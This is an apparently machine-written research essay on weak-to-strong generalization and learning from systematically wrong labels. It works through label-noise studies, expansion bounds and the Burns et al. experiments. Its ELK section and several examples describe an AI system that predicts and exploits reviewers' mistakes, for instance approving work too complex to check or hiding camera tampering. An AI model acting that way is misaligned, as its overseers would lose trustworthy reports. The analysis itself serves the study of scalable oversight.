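
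1. Train a first network for a short time and list the training images that it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on all the images, repeating the listed ones many times.

On Waterbirds, the worst group made up only 1.2% of the training images, and the first network's list caught 87.5% of it. The second network reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for a network trained once. (This is higher than Sagawa and colleagues' 60.0% partly because the researchers chose its settings to do well on the worst group.)

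Suppose the first stage works as hoped on the reviewer's labels, and the model learns to approve sound programs. Its "mistakes" are then her 60 false approvals. If the second stage repeats each of these 20 times, they count as 1,200 cases against 940 others. Soundness then fits only 44% of the new training data, while "looks good" still fits all of it. If the first model has instead learned to predict the reviewer, it makes no such "mistakes", and the second stage changes nothing.

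*Just Train Twice* also needs a small set of images with known groups, which the researchers used to choose settings such as the length of the first stage. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%. It is easy to find people who can label these images, since they only have to recognise, say, a duck in a forest. But when work is too hard for its judges, the equivalent set would consist of outputs that look sound and that someone knows are unsound.

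### When some of the labels are wrong

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels confirm that these methods are fragile. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) flipped 30% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2%.

They then flipped labels only in the two minority groups, those in which bird and background do not match. One method they tested, designed to handle wrong labels, corrects each label by looking at similar examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of the minority labels flipped, but 7.5% with 60% flipped. The minority groups contain only 240 of the 4,795 images, so even at 60% just 3% of all the labels were wrong, and a developer looking at the overall error rate would have had almost no warning.

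A large loss can mean that an example is unusual or that its label is wrong. Methods for minority groups give high-loss examples more weight, while methods for wrong labels usually give them less. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022) uses a simple mathematical model to argue that the size of the loss can fail to distinguish unusual examples from mislabeled ones.

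Jo and colleagues had more success with a different signal. They compared each training image with a small reference set that had correct labels and known groups, and gave more weight to images that resembled the minority examples in their labelled class. A landbird mislabelled "waterbird" does not look much like a real waterbird on land, so it gets little weight. With 60% of the minority labels flipped, the method's worst-group accuracy was still 78.3%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also uses a small trusted set, and its method gave mislabelled minority examples almost no weight. It recommends that developers with a limited budget spend more of it on the quality of that set.

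This is good advice where experts can provide a set of trusted examples. On tasks that nobody can judge reliably, those examples would contain the same mistakes as the rest. Jo and colleagues also flipped labels at random within the groups they chose, whereas a reviewer's systematic errors depend on how the work looks. I expect comparing work with trusted examples to catch fewer of these errors, because an unsound program that looks right may well resemble the sound ones.

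### Which of two features a model learns

A model's own preference between two features is easiest to measure when the features coincide perfectly in training, because the labels then favour neither. Suppose someone trains a language model to distinguish computer code containing Spanish text from English prose. The model could learn to recognise either the language or the code, and its answers on Spanish prose show which it learned.

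In recent experiments of this kind, the model learned the language. The experiments covered 37 features of text and mostly used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The results were consistent enough for researchers to give each feature a strength rating, like a chess player's. The difference between two ratings correctly predicted which feature a fine-tuned model would learn in about nine out of ten new pairings. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest. Harmfulness was a stronger competitor in a larger model.

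These results count against the simplest version of the hope. The contrast between accurate and false statements is close to "is good", yet the models tended to learn something more superficial, even though none of the labels counted against accuracy. A reviewer's systematic errors would add to that tendency. However, a small model may not know which statements are false, and the hope concerns models that know more than their judges. Developers can also influence the outcome, since naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned models towards it.

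### A teacher and a student with different minorities

Liu, Dong and Lei apply the idea of minority groups to weak-to-strong training. Their teacher first learns from a set of labelled examples in which a share η_ℓ belongs to the minority group, such as cows and camels on unusual backgrounds. It then labels a second set, with a minority share of η_u, and the student learns from those labels. If the two shares are equal and the teacher labels enough examples, the student always outperforms the teacher. If the shares differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows, and the student can do worse than the teacher however many examples the teacher labels.

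The formulas are simplest when the teacher and student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the teacher labels an unlimited number of examples. Apart from a common factor, the average squared errors are then

teacher's error = 1 + k + M(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + M(η_u − η_ℓ)²

Here η_t is the minority share in the test data, k is the number of dimensions the teacher uses to represent the background, and M measures how far apart the two groups are in that representation. The student in effect learns the teacher's average behavior on the student's data. That average is most accurate when the student's data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

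With k = 1, M = 20 and a balanced test set (η_t = 0.5), the formulas give the following errors.

| Teacher's minority share η_ℓ | Student's minority share η_u | Teacher's error | Student's error | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |

In the second row, the student does worse than its teacher. In the last row, it still does better than its teacher, but balancing its data removes most of the gain seen in the third row. This is surprising because balancing the data is a standard way to reduce spurious correlations.

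Liu, Dong and Lei found the same pattern in image recognition. They used Waterbirds, BFFHQ (faces in which age correlates with gender), ImageNet-9 (objects whose type correlates with their background) and a set of cat and dog images in which most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Adding minority examples to the student's data helped when the teacher had learned from balanced data. But when the teacher had learned from the original data, in which the minority share was at most 5%, the student gained most if its own data was similarly imbalanced, and gained less as that data became more balanced.

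Their remedy retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalises it less for confidently contradicting the teacher. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4% on BFFHQ to 12% on ImageNet-9. All three failures occurred when the teacher had learned from imbalanced data and the student's data were balanced. In that setting, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group, so the remedy worked partly by dropping cases that the teacher was poorly prepared to label.

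Two features of the theory limit what it can say about human judges. One is that a minority share stops at one half by definition. It also counts unusual inputs, whatever their labels, so no value of η_u represents a majority-error regime. (Theorems about correcting wrong labels often have a one-half limit of their own. For instance, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) assumes that fewer than half of the labels are flipped.)

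The comparison is also limited because the teacher could in principle represent the truth. Liu, Dong and Lei prove that with unlimited training data it would learn the correct rule exactly, even from imbalanced examples. Its mistakes come from training on too few examples, with noisy labels. A reviewer who can't follow a proof may lack the necessary concepts, and more practice of the same kind might not supply them. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises theoretical work closer to this case. In that work, students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct these, and weak labels can miss aspects of a task that the teacher can't represent.

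### When a judge practised on easy tasks labels hard ones

People learn to judge work mainly from cases where they eventually find out the answer, and these are probably easier than the tasks developers will most want help with. A code reviewer may have practised on programs of which one in ten was unusual, then have to judge AI-written programs of which half are unusual. This resembles the last row of the table. If the result carries over, her labels on the unfamiliar programs will help the student less than one might expect, and collecting more of them will not solve the problem.

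It might then be better if she labeled mostly familiar programs and the developer relied on the student to extend what it learns. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalization. In the table, the student that learned from mostly typical examples had an error of 1.0 on the balanced test, compared with 4.2 for the student that learned from a balanced set.

However, the theory assumes that the same rule determines the right answer in both groups, which may not hold for hard tasks. A few test runs may be good evidence that a short program works but poor evidence that a long one does, so the reviewer's approval would mean something different on the harder work. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this kind of change "supervision drift". In its case study of gene activity in cells, models learned useful patterns from imperfect labels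 within one setting but failed when tested at other time points. A more flexible model did better in the original setting but still failed at other time points.

An experiment on image recognition produced worse results than one would expect from the last row of the table. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. The student model trained on those labels did worse than the weak model on 11 of the 19 kinds. When the weak model labelled ordinary photographs instead, the student outperformed it.

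Jeon and colleagues' remedy uses several weak models. The student begins with the examples on which they all agree, then learns how much weight to give each model on the rest. It usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate weak model, without having any correct labels. The method outperformed the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data, where the weak models varied much more in accuracy than on familiar data.

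Human judges may also differ in how well they handle unfamiliar work, and a student could benefit from those differences. But the student would start from the cases on which the judges agree, and these can include shared mistakes. If every judge believed that Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania, the student would start with that answer, and changing the weights could not correct it.

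## What does a student learn where wrong labels outnumber right ones?

Suppose an AI system submits 100 nearly identical proofs, each with the same flawed step. The reviewer rejects 70 of them and, perhaps because she is tired, approves the other 30. Nothing in the proofs separates the 30 from the 70, so a student model trained on her verdicts has to treat them all alike. Rejecting all 100 contradicts 30 of her labels, while approving them all contradicts 70, so the student learns to reject them. It makes no mistakes on these proofs, although 30% of its training labels were wrong.

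Now suppose she approves 70 and rejects 30. Approving all 100 contradicts fewer of her labels than rejecting them all, so the student approves every proof. The student's error rate on these proofs is therefore 100%, compared with her 70%.

The student in effect takes a majority vote of the labels on similar cases. More labels therefore help if the reviewer is more likely to reject each flawed proof than to approve it. If she is more likely to approve it, they make the student's error more certain.

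Most students produce a probability rather than a verdict. If labelers approved 70 of 100 flawed proofs, a well-fitted student gives each flawed proof a 70% chance of approval. The student then approves all of them if the developer takes the more probable verdict, but the error rate stays at 70% if the developer draws verdicts at random from those probabilities. When labelers approved only 30, taking the more probable verdict removes the error, while random draws keep it at 30%.

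A reward model has a similar turning point when raters compare responses in pairs. The usual formula for the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If raters prefer flawed proofs to sound ones in 70% of comparisons, the fitted score of a flawed proof is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they prefer them in 30%, it is lower by the same amount. An assistant trained against these scores moves towards flawed proofs in the first case and away from them in the second.

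### Wrong about a concept, right about its opposite

With two possible labels, data that are 70% wrong about a concept are 70% right about its opposite. If a reviewer approves 70% of invalid proofs and rejects 70% of valid ones, her labels look the same as those of a fairly good reviewer who was asked to approve invalid proofs.

To see this formally, take n labels, of which k match the concept "approve valid proofs". If the labeller errs independently with probability ε, the probability of getting these labels is

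(1 − ε)^k × ε^(n − k)

Under the opposite concept, n − k labels match. If the labeller's error rate is 1 − ε, each match has probability ε and each mismatch has probability 1 − ε, which gives the same expression. The two explanations therefore fit the labels equally well, however many there are.

The labels alone can't show whether the labeller is mostly right or mostly wrong, so the student may have to rely on its initial assumptions. Suppose it starts with odds of 99 to 1 that she is right more often than wrong. If she is wrong 70% of the time, the student will favour the wrong concept by 99 to 1, and more of her labels will not change those odds.

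A few trusted labels can overcome initial odds of 99 to 1 against the true concept. If an expert is right 90% of the time and her errors are independent, each of her labels that favours the true concept multiplies its odds by nine, so three such labels multiply them by 729. In the image experiments by Jo and colleagues, the method that used a small set of trusted examples also still performed well when most of the minority groups' labels were wrong.

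Trusted labels can be so effective because the student may have separated the cases correctly and only misnamed them. A network that calls every handwritten 1 a "7" still recognises the digit 1, and someone who can read the digits needs very few examples to correct the names. But people can't supply such examples for proofs that no one can check.

What the student learns could also depend on its knowledge of the subject. Suppose the reviewer is reliable on most kinds of proof, and the student learned in earlier training that the flawed step is invalid. The rule "approve valid proofs" then fits most of her labels, with the 100 flawed proofs as an exception. If the student tends to learn simple rules, it might not learn the exception.

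Suppose the student weighs fit against simplicity and expects one label in ten to be wrong. If 70 of the 100 flawed proofs were approved, adding the exception lets the student match 70 labels it had missed, but makes it miss 30 it had matched, for a net gain of 40. Each additional match makes the labels nine times as probable, so the exception improves the fit by a factor of 9^40, or about 127 bits. The student would refuse the exception only if describing it took more than 127 bits, about as much as 16 characters of plain text. With 1,000 such proofs, the threshold would be ten times higher. Neural networks do not do this calculation explicitly, but it suggests that a general preference for simplicity gives little protection against a large family of similar mistakes.

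### A theory of when students correct their teachers

Real cases are rarely as alike as the 100 proofs. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student can still correct its teacher's mistakes. It treats the teacher as either right or wrong on each case, rather than treating mistakes as random noise, because a weaker model that mislabels a certain film review will mislabel it every time.

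Their theory starts with neighbourhoods, which are sets of similar cases. The neighbours of a film review might be its paraphrases. A student is robust at a case if it gives that case and all its neighbours the same label. Suppose the teacher has mislabelled one review but labelled several of its paraphrases correctly. A student that is robust at that review can't copy the mistake without mislabelling the paraphrases too.

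This helps only if mislabelled cases have correctly labelled neighbours, and the theory calls the condition for this expansion. Take all the cases with the same true label and divide them into "good" cases, which the teacher labelled correctly, and "bad" cases, which it mislabelled. Let U be a set of good cases, and N(U) all the neighbours of its members. Expansion with parameters c and q means that

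share of the bad cases in N(U) > c × (share of the good cases in U)

whenever U contains more than a share q of the good cases. If c is 0.8, for instance, a set with half of the good cases must have more than 40% of the bad cases as neighbours. Only sets on which some available student would be both robust and correct have to meet the condition.

Let α be the teacher's error rate among cases with a given true label. Let D be the share of these cases on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and N the share on which it is not robust. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan prove that

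student's true error rate ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c) + N × 2α / (1 − 2α)

provided that the student fits the labels reasonably well and is robust on enough cases. Without expansion, one could only say that the student's error rate is at most D + α, because all its disagreements with the teacher might be new mistakes. Expansion rules out the worst of these possibilities. If α is 20%, D is 15%, c is 0.9 and N is zero, the bound is 8%, compared with 35% without expansion.

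The theory assumes that α is below one half for each true label. As α approaches that limit, the factor 2α/(1 − 2α) grows without bound, so even a few cases on which the student is not robust can make the guarantee useless. The theorem also requires q to be below 0.75 × (1 − 2α), which shrinks to zero, so smaller and smaller sets must have enough mislabelled neighbours.

| Teacher's error rate α | Factor 2α/(1 − 2α) | Added to the bound if N is 2% | q must be below |
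|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.5 points | 0.6 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 3 points | 0.3 |
| 45% | 9 | 18 points | 0.075 |
| 49% | 49 | 98 points | 0.015 |

Another result in the paper relaxes the robustness requirement, so the student only has to give most cases the same label as most of their neighbours, but the limit of one half still applies. Beyond that limit, a student that treats similar cases alike can amplify the teacher's mistakes, as it did with the 70 approved proofs.

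*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) also finds a sharp division, in a different mathematical model, between students that generalize successfully and students that guess at random. Guessing would be a milder failure than the one with the 100 proofs, where the student is wrong every time.

### A test on film reviews

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested their theory on IMDb film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier built on SentenceBERT, an existing model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers.

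They treated paraphrases as neighbours and estimated expansion by having language models rewrite reviews. For a mislabelled review, for example, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase containing the word that would have produced the correct label. The results below cover the reviews that the rule labelled. The student's error and disagreement rates are the worst of five training runs, and the bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem.

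| True label | Labels wrong | Student disagreed with labels | Expansion c | Bound on student's error | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

On negative reviews, the student corrected well over half of the error. On positive reviews, it did slightly worse than the rule, even though two thirds of their labels were correct. An error rate below one half therefore does not guarantee that the student will correct the errors. The mislabelled positive reviews had fewer correctly labelled neighbours, and the theory correctly indicated which group would improve.

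This is encouraging for the theory, but the test covered only two groups of reviews. The researchers also had no efficient way to find the set with the worst expansion, so they estimated it from a sample of trained students.

The choice of student also mattered. A student that counts individual words could reproduce the rule exactly, including every mistake, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". The SentenceBERT student could not fit the mistakes as easily, because it represents reviews with similar meanings similarly, whichever of the two words they contain.

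### What the one-half limit means for a reviewer

For a reviewer who approves or rejects work, the theory's two groups are sound and unsound outputs. Her error rate is f on unsound outputs, the share she approves, and 1 − t on sound outputs, the share she rejects. The theory therefore requires f to be below one half and t to be above it. It sets no limit on W, the share of her approvals that are wrong, so correction can remain possible even when most of her approvals are wrong.

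Two of the reviewers invented earlier show the difference. The careful reviewer, who approves 90% of sound programs and 20% of unsound ones, satisfies the condition even when only one program in ten is sound and 67% of her approvals are wrong. The other reviewer favours unsound work, approving 60% of sound programs and 80% of unsound ones. When 95% of programs are sound, she still fails the condition, although only 7% of her approvals are wrong.

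Suppose each reviewer labels 1,000 programs, and the student can separate sound programs from unsound ones well enough to give each group a single verdict.

| | Careful reviewer, p = 0.1 | Reviewer who favours unsound work, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Her wrong share of approvals (W) | 67% | 7% |
| Her overall error rate (e) | 19% | 42% |
| What the student learns | Approve sound programs, reject unsound ones | Approve everything |
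| Student's overall error rate | 0% | 5% |
| Student's false-approval rate | 0% | 100% |

The first student corrects all 180 false approvals, although they outnumber the 90 right labels. The second student's overall error rate is 5%, far lower than its teacher's. A developer who looked only at that figure might call the training a success, although the student can no longer reject anything.

Some measurements of f with real people are above one half. Participants in the COVID-19 study ended up agreeing with false advice 63% of the time. In the experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training the model raised people's false-approval rates from below one half to well above it on both versions of the question-answering task, and to just below one half on programs. A new student that learned from the question-answering verdicts could have corrected the mistakes people made before the model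 was trained, but might have amplified the ones they made afterward.

The average error rate can also be below one half while the rate in some families of cases is above it. Suppose there are ten families of 100 unsound proofs, each with its own characteristic flaw. The reviewer approves 10% of the proofs in nine families and 70% in the tenth, or 160 of the 1,000, so f is 16%. A student that gives each family a single verdict rejects the first nine and approves the tenth. This lowers f to 10% but raises the error rate in the tenth family from 70% to 100%.

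Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan allow for this in principle, since their results also apply when the cases are divided more finely than by true label. The teacher's error rate must then be below one half in every part. To get a guarantee for the tenth family, a developer would have to know that it existed and measure f there separately.

### When correctly labelled cases are close by

Even on a set where most of the teacher's labels are wrong, a student can sometimes correct them if it treats those cases like others that the teacher labels well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on the same theory to explain how. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both teacher and student can use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The teacher is fairly reliable on any case with an easy pattern and highly unreliable on cases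 with only a hard one.

The useful cases contain both patterns. The teacher labels them correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn from those labels what the hard pattern means. It can then apply what it learned to cases without the easy pattern. In a simulation on artificial data, a student trained with very few of these overlapping cases struggled with the hard pattern and sometimes lost accuracy on easy cases too. As the share of overlapping cases grew, the student's accuracy rose until it nearly matched that of a student trained on correct labels.

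In the proof example, suppose 300 proofs contain the flawed step and also give a wrong answer for some small number that the reviewer can check. She approves only 30 of these. Another 100 proofs contain the same step but pass all her checks, and she approves 70 of them. She has then approved 100 of the 400 proofs, or 25%. A student that recognises the step and treats all 400 alike will reject them all, including the 70 she wrongly approved from the second group.

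However, that student contradicts 100 of the labels. A student that rejects the first 300 proofs and approves the other 100 fits the labels better, contradicting only 60, because it has learned to recognise when her checks will fail to find the flaw. The correction works only if the student can't easily tell the two kinds of proof apart or has some other reason to treat them alike.

The theorem by Shin and colleagues leaves the same difficulty open. Let ε be the teacher's error rate on cases with only the hard pattern, and D the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher on them. Let m be the share of correctly labelled overlapping cases on which the student disagrees with the teacher, plus the share on which it is not robust. The student's error rate on the hard cases is then at most

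D + ε − 2cε(1 − m)

This expression stays finite when ε reaches one half. If ε is 0.7, c is 0.95 and m is 0.02, a student that disagrees with the teacher on 70% of the hard cases has an error rate of at most about 10%. But the theorem doesn't show that training will produce such a student, and the labels on the hard cases push the student towards agreeing with the teacher. Shin and colleagues assume that those labels are too unreliable to teach the student much. That is plausible if the errors look random to the student, but less so if a recognisable kind of proof usually gets approved.

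It might be better to leave such cases unlabelled. If the reviewer declined to judge the 100 proofs that pass her checks, the student would have only the 300 labels on the others, 90% of them correct, and it would get no reward for treating the 100 differently. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan also prove a bound for unlabelled cases, which again requires the teacher's error rate on labelled cases to be below one half. In their film-review test, the student was wrong on 29% of the positive reviews that the rule had not labelled and 35% of those it had. On negative reviews, it was wrong on 16% of the unlabelled ones and 4% of the labelled ones. Missing labels were a disadvantage on negative reviews, where the rule's labels were good, but perhaps an advantage on positive reviews, where they were poor.

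The developer would have to know which cases to leave out. Shin and colleagues look for them among those where the weak teacher is least confident. This may work when the teacher is a small model, but it is riskier with people, who were often confident in popular wrong answers in Koriat's experiments. A reviewer asked to skip the proofs she was unsure about might keep the ones she confidently misjudges.

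### Random labels and shared mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, argues more broadly against learning from human ratings. He says raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that perfectly predicted their ratings would also predict their errors, and one that maximised their ratings would seek out cases where they mistakenly give high scores.

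In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist objects that neural networks can tolerate a huge number of wrong labels. If so, biased human ratings might reduce performance only slightly. The evidence comes from experiments that David Rolnick and colleagues published in 2017, in which networks learned to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every clean one.

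Even when most labels are wrong, the correct label can still be the most common one. Suppose images of the digit 0 have 210 labels, of which 10 are clean and 200 are drawn at random from the ten digits. About 20 of the random labels will be "0" by chance, which makes about 30 correct labels. The other 180 or so, 86% of the total, are wrong, but they are spread across nine digits, so each wrong digit appears only about 20 times, compared with 30 for "0".

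More generally, suppose there are K possible labels, a share ν of the labels is wrong, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other K − 1 possibilities. The right label is the most common as long as 1 − ν is greater than ν/(K − 1), which simplifies to

ν < (K − 1) / K

With ten possible labels, up to 90% of the labels given can be wrong, compared with 50% when there are only two. The limit can also fall to 50% with ten possible labels if all the mistakes agree. If the same 180 wrong labels were all "6", they would outnumber the correct ones six to one, and the network would probably learn "6".

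Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the wrong labels on digits that are easily confused with the right one, but they kept the right label at least as common as any other. A participant in an online discussion of the dialogue pointed out that accuracy was close to 90% when the right label was slightly more common, but dropped to about 50% when a wrong label was equally common. The experiments therefore show tolerance for scattered errors and for shared errors that stay in the minority, but not what happens when most of the labels for a case share the same mistake.

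The participants disagreed about what this implies for Yudkowsky's argument. One side noted that a habit such as labelling many 1s as "7" is regular and easy to describe, so by his argument it should cause a noticeable loss even when it affects only a minority of the labels. The experiments found little loss. It also pointed out that larger students kept improving in the weak-to-strong experiments while the teacher stayed the same. This side accepted that labelling mistakes can cause serious problems, but denied that they are an obvious cause of catastrophe.

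The other side replied that the experiments obscure what the network has learned because they score only its most probable answer. If 20% of the 1s are labeled "7", a network that predicts labels well should give "7" a probability of about 20% when it sees a 1. Its most probable answer stays correct until more of the 1s are labeled "7" than "1". On this account, accuracy should stay high up to that point and then fall almost to zero.

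That account explains the sudden drop, but it doesn't fit all the results. If it were complete, accuracy should have stayed almost level while the right label was still the most common. Instead, accuracy declined gradually as noise was added. The extra noise may have made the right label harder to learn from a limited number of examples.

Both sides' reasoning suggests that a network will learn the most common label, right or wrong. The two sides disagree about how much wrong labels matter when they are in the minority, and the answer depends partly on how people use the trained model. A classifier that always gives its most probable answer hides these errors. A language model that samples its answers from its probabilities would repeat them about as often as they appeared in its training labels.

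The optimist's evidence is also less relevant to human feedback than it seems. Raters who approve or reject work, or choose between two responses, use only two labels, so their mistakes can't scatter across many wrong ones. Mistakes can scatter in open-ended answers, but people often make the same mistake. If most raters believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, they will reward a model for saying so, even if the model has read many documents that name Harrisburg. Developers who share the belief may not notice the error.

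A participant in the same discussion used the charts by Burns and colleagues to estimate roughly how much students copy their teachers in practice. By this estimate, the weak teacher answered about 60% of language questions correctly, and a typical student agreed with it on 90% of those questions and 70% of the rest. The student's error rate was therefore 0.1 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 34%, and 28 of those 34 percentage points came from repeating the teacher's mistakes. The participant concluded that learning the teacher's errors was already the main thing limiting the student's performance.

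Another participant objected that the student might have made many of those mistakes anyway. Two related models often find the same questions hard, even if both learn from correct labels. The performance gap recovered gives a rough way to separate these causes. The student in this example scores 66%, 6 points above its teacher. If it recovered half the gap, as GPT-4 typically did, a student trained on correct labels would have scored 72%. The teacher's mistakes would then account for about 6 points of the student's error, not 28.

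## Is it enough that errors are few overall, if the student can predict where they fall?

The overall error rate can be low even when most of the labels on some set of tasks are wrong. Suppose a reviewer judges outputs on 1,000 tasks. She mislabels 3% of the outputs on the 900 easy tasks and 70% on the 100 hard ones, where the rate is the same for sound and unsound outputs. Her overall error rate is only 9.7%, but 72% of her errors fall on the hard tasks.

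If a student can't tell hard tasks from easy ones, the 97 wrong labels look like scattered noise, and the best it can do is give the correct verdict everywhere. A student that can tell them apart does better by giving the correct verdict on easy tasks and the opposite verdict on hard ones.

| | 900 easy tasks | 100 hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 27 | 70 | 97 |
| Labels matched by correct verdicts everywhere | 873 | 30 | 903 |
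| Labels matched by reversing the verdict on hard tasks | 873 | 70 | 943 |

The second student is wrong on every hard task and no easy one, so its overall error rate is 10%, almost the same as the reviewer's. But if half of its later tasks were hard, it would be wrong 50% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the reviewer. A developer who looked only at the overall error rates might wrongly conclude that the student judges about as well as the reviewer.

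The student may not need to work out the truth to learn to reverse it. Suppose 70 of the 100 hard outputs are unsound and the reviewer approves all 100 because she can't find anything wrong with them. Her labels are again 70% wrong, and the student can match every one with the simple rule "approve anything too complicated for her to check".

The student has to recognise hard tasks fairly accurately. In the first version of the example, reversing the correct verdict on a hard task gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 matching labels on average, while doing so on an easy task by mistake loses 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. If the student recognises all 100 hard tasks, it matches more labels than it would by giving correct verdicts everywhere, as long as it mistakes no more than 42 of the 900 easy tasks for hard ones. Few errors overall are therefore enough only if the student is bad at predicting where they fall.

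### Reporting the truth and predicting the verdict

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the two rules a student might learn from such labels. Their example is an AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the forecast footage. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would still look fine, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it without somehow representing the tampering.

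To get at this information, developers could train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal state. One possible reporter, the "direct translator", works out from that state what has happened, as far as the system represents it, and expresses this in human terms. Another, the "human simulator", predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

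If the people labeling the training examples make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than a truthful reporter does, because it reproduces those mistakes. In the 1,000-task example, reporting the truth matches 903 labels, while predicting the human verdict matches at least 943. Christiano and colleagues stress that even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee a truthful reporter. When people fully understand a situation, their conclusions match what happened, so both reporters give the same answers. Which one training produces then depends on which is easier to learn.

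The direct translator might be easier, since the predictor already represents what is going on. But the predictor's internal state may be organised very differently from human thought. It might record what is at each point in space, for example, while people think about objects such as a diamond in a robber's bag. A predictor that forecasts human behaviour also needs a model of how people think, which a human simulator could reuse. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they count a method as a failure if they can describe one plausible situation where it produces the human simulator. They show that this could happen but don't estimate how often it would.

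### The same error rate with different patterns

In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran several experiments on how much the pattern of a supervisor's errors matters. The simplest used a language model's internal representations of science questions. The weak supervisors were linear classifiers with access to only some of the features in these representations. The student had access to all of them, so it could reproduce every one of its supervisor's verdicts, and it did little better than its supervisor.

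The researchers then started with correct labels and flipped some at random until they were as inaccurate as the weak supervisor's. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to a weak supervisor's labels, and the student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, returning to roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

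They also varied the pattern of errors when fine-tuning whole models on language tasks. They again started from correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model had got wrong, but chose which ones to flip in several ways. In one version they flipped labels at random, and in another they flipped the label of every prompt above a certain length. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. Students learned the errors on long prompts quickly, presumably because length is easy to detect. Labels from a real weak model fell between these two cases, since students tended to learn those mistakes only later in training.

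In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt giving the weak model's opinion on whether the answer was correct, so the student could predict the supervisor's verdict by copying it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

A student that is good at predicting people could infer a reviewer's verdict from the work itself, even though no reviewer would attach her verdict to the work before the student sees it.

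### Why extra confidence did not help

Burns and colleagues repeated the test with their most successful method on language tasks, the extra training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability towards the supervisor's label. With this term, the confidence loss, the target becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own verdict)

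The student's own verdict counts as 1 if it currently leans towards "correct" and 0 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer an 80% chance of being correct, but the student leans towards "incorrect". With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student to keep its own verdict. If the student had agreed with the supervisor, the target would have been 0.95.

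The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels dominate at first. For the largest students, α passes one half about 13% of the way through training, and after that the student's own prediction outweighs even a fully confident label. The method therefore works only if the student's predictions tend to be right by then. On the original tasks they often were, and the PGR rose to about 0.8. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had learned from.

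When the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, the PGR with the confidence loss was only 0.046. The reported uncertainty was about 0.11, so the average benefit may have been zero, although several tasks did improve. The student had probably learned to copy the verdict early on, and the confidence loss then made it more confident in the verdicts it copied.

Burns and colleagues also set the threshold for the student's verdicts so that exactly half of each batch counted as correct. This suited their balanced tests, but a developer relying on human review usually doesn't know what share of the outputs is correct. They suggest estimating the share from the supervisor's predictions when the data are unbalanced, but a lenient reviewer would make this estimate too high.

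### How much of the error was imitation?

These experiments are also relevant to the online dispute about how much students copy their supervisors. One participant blamed the supervisor's mistakes for 28 of a typical student's 34 percentage points of error, while another thought the student might have made many of those mistakes anyway.

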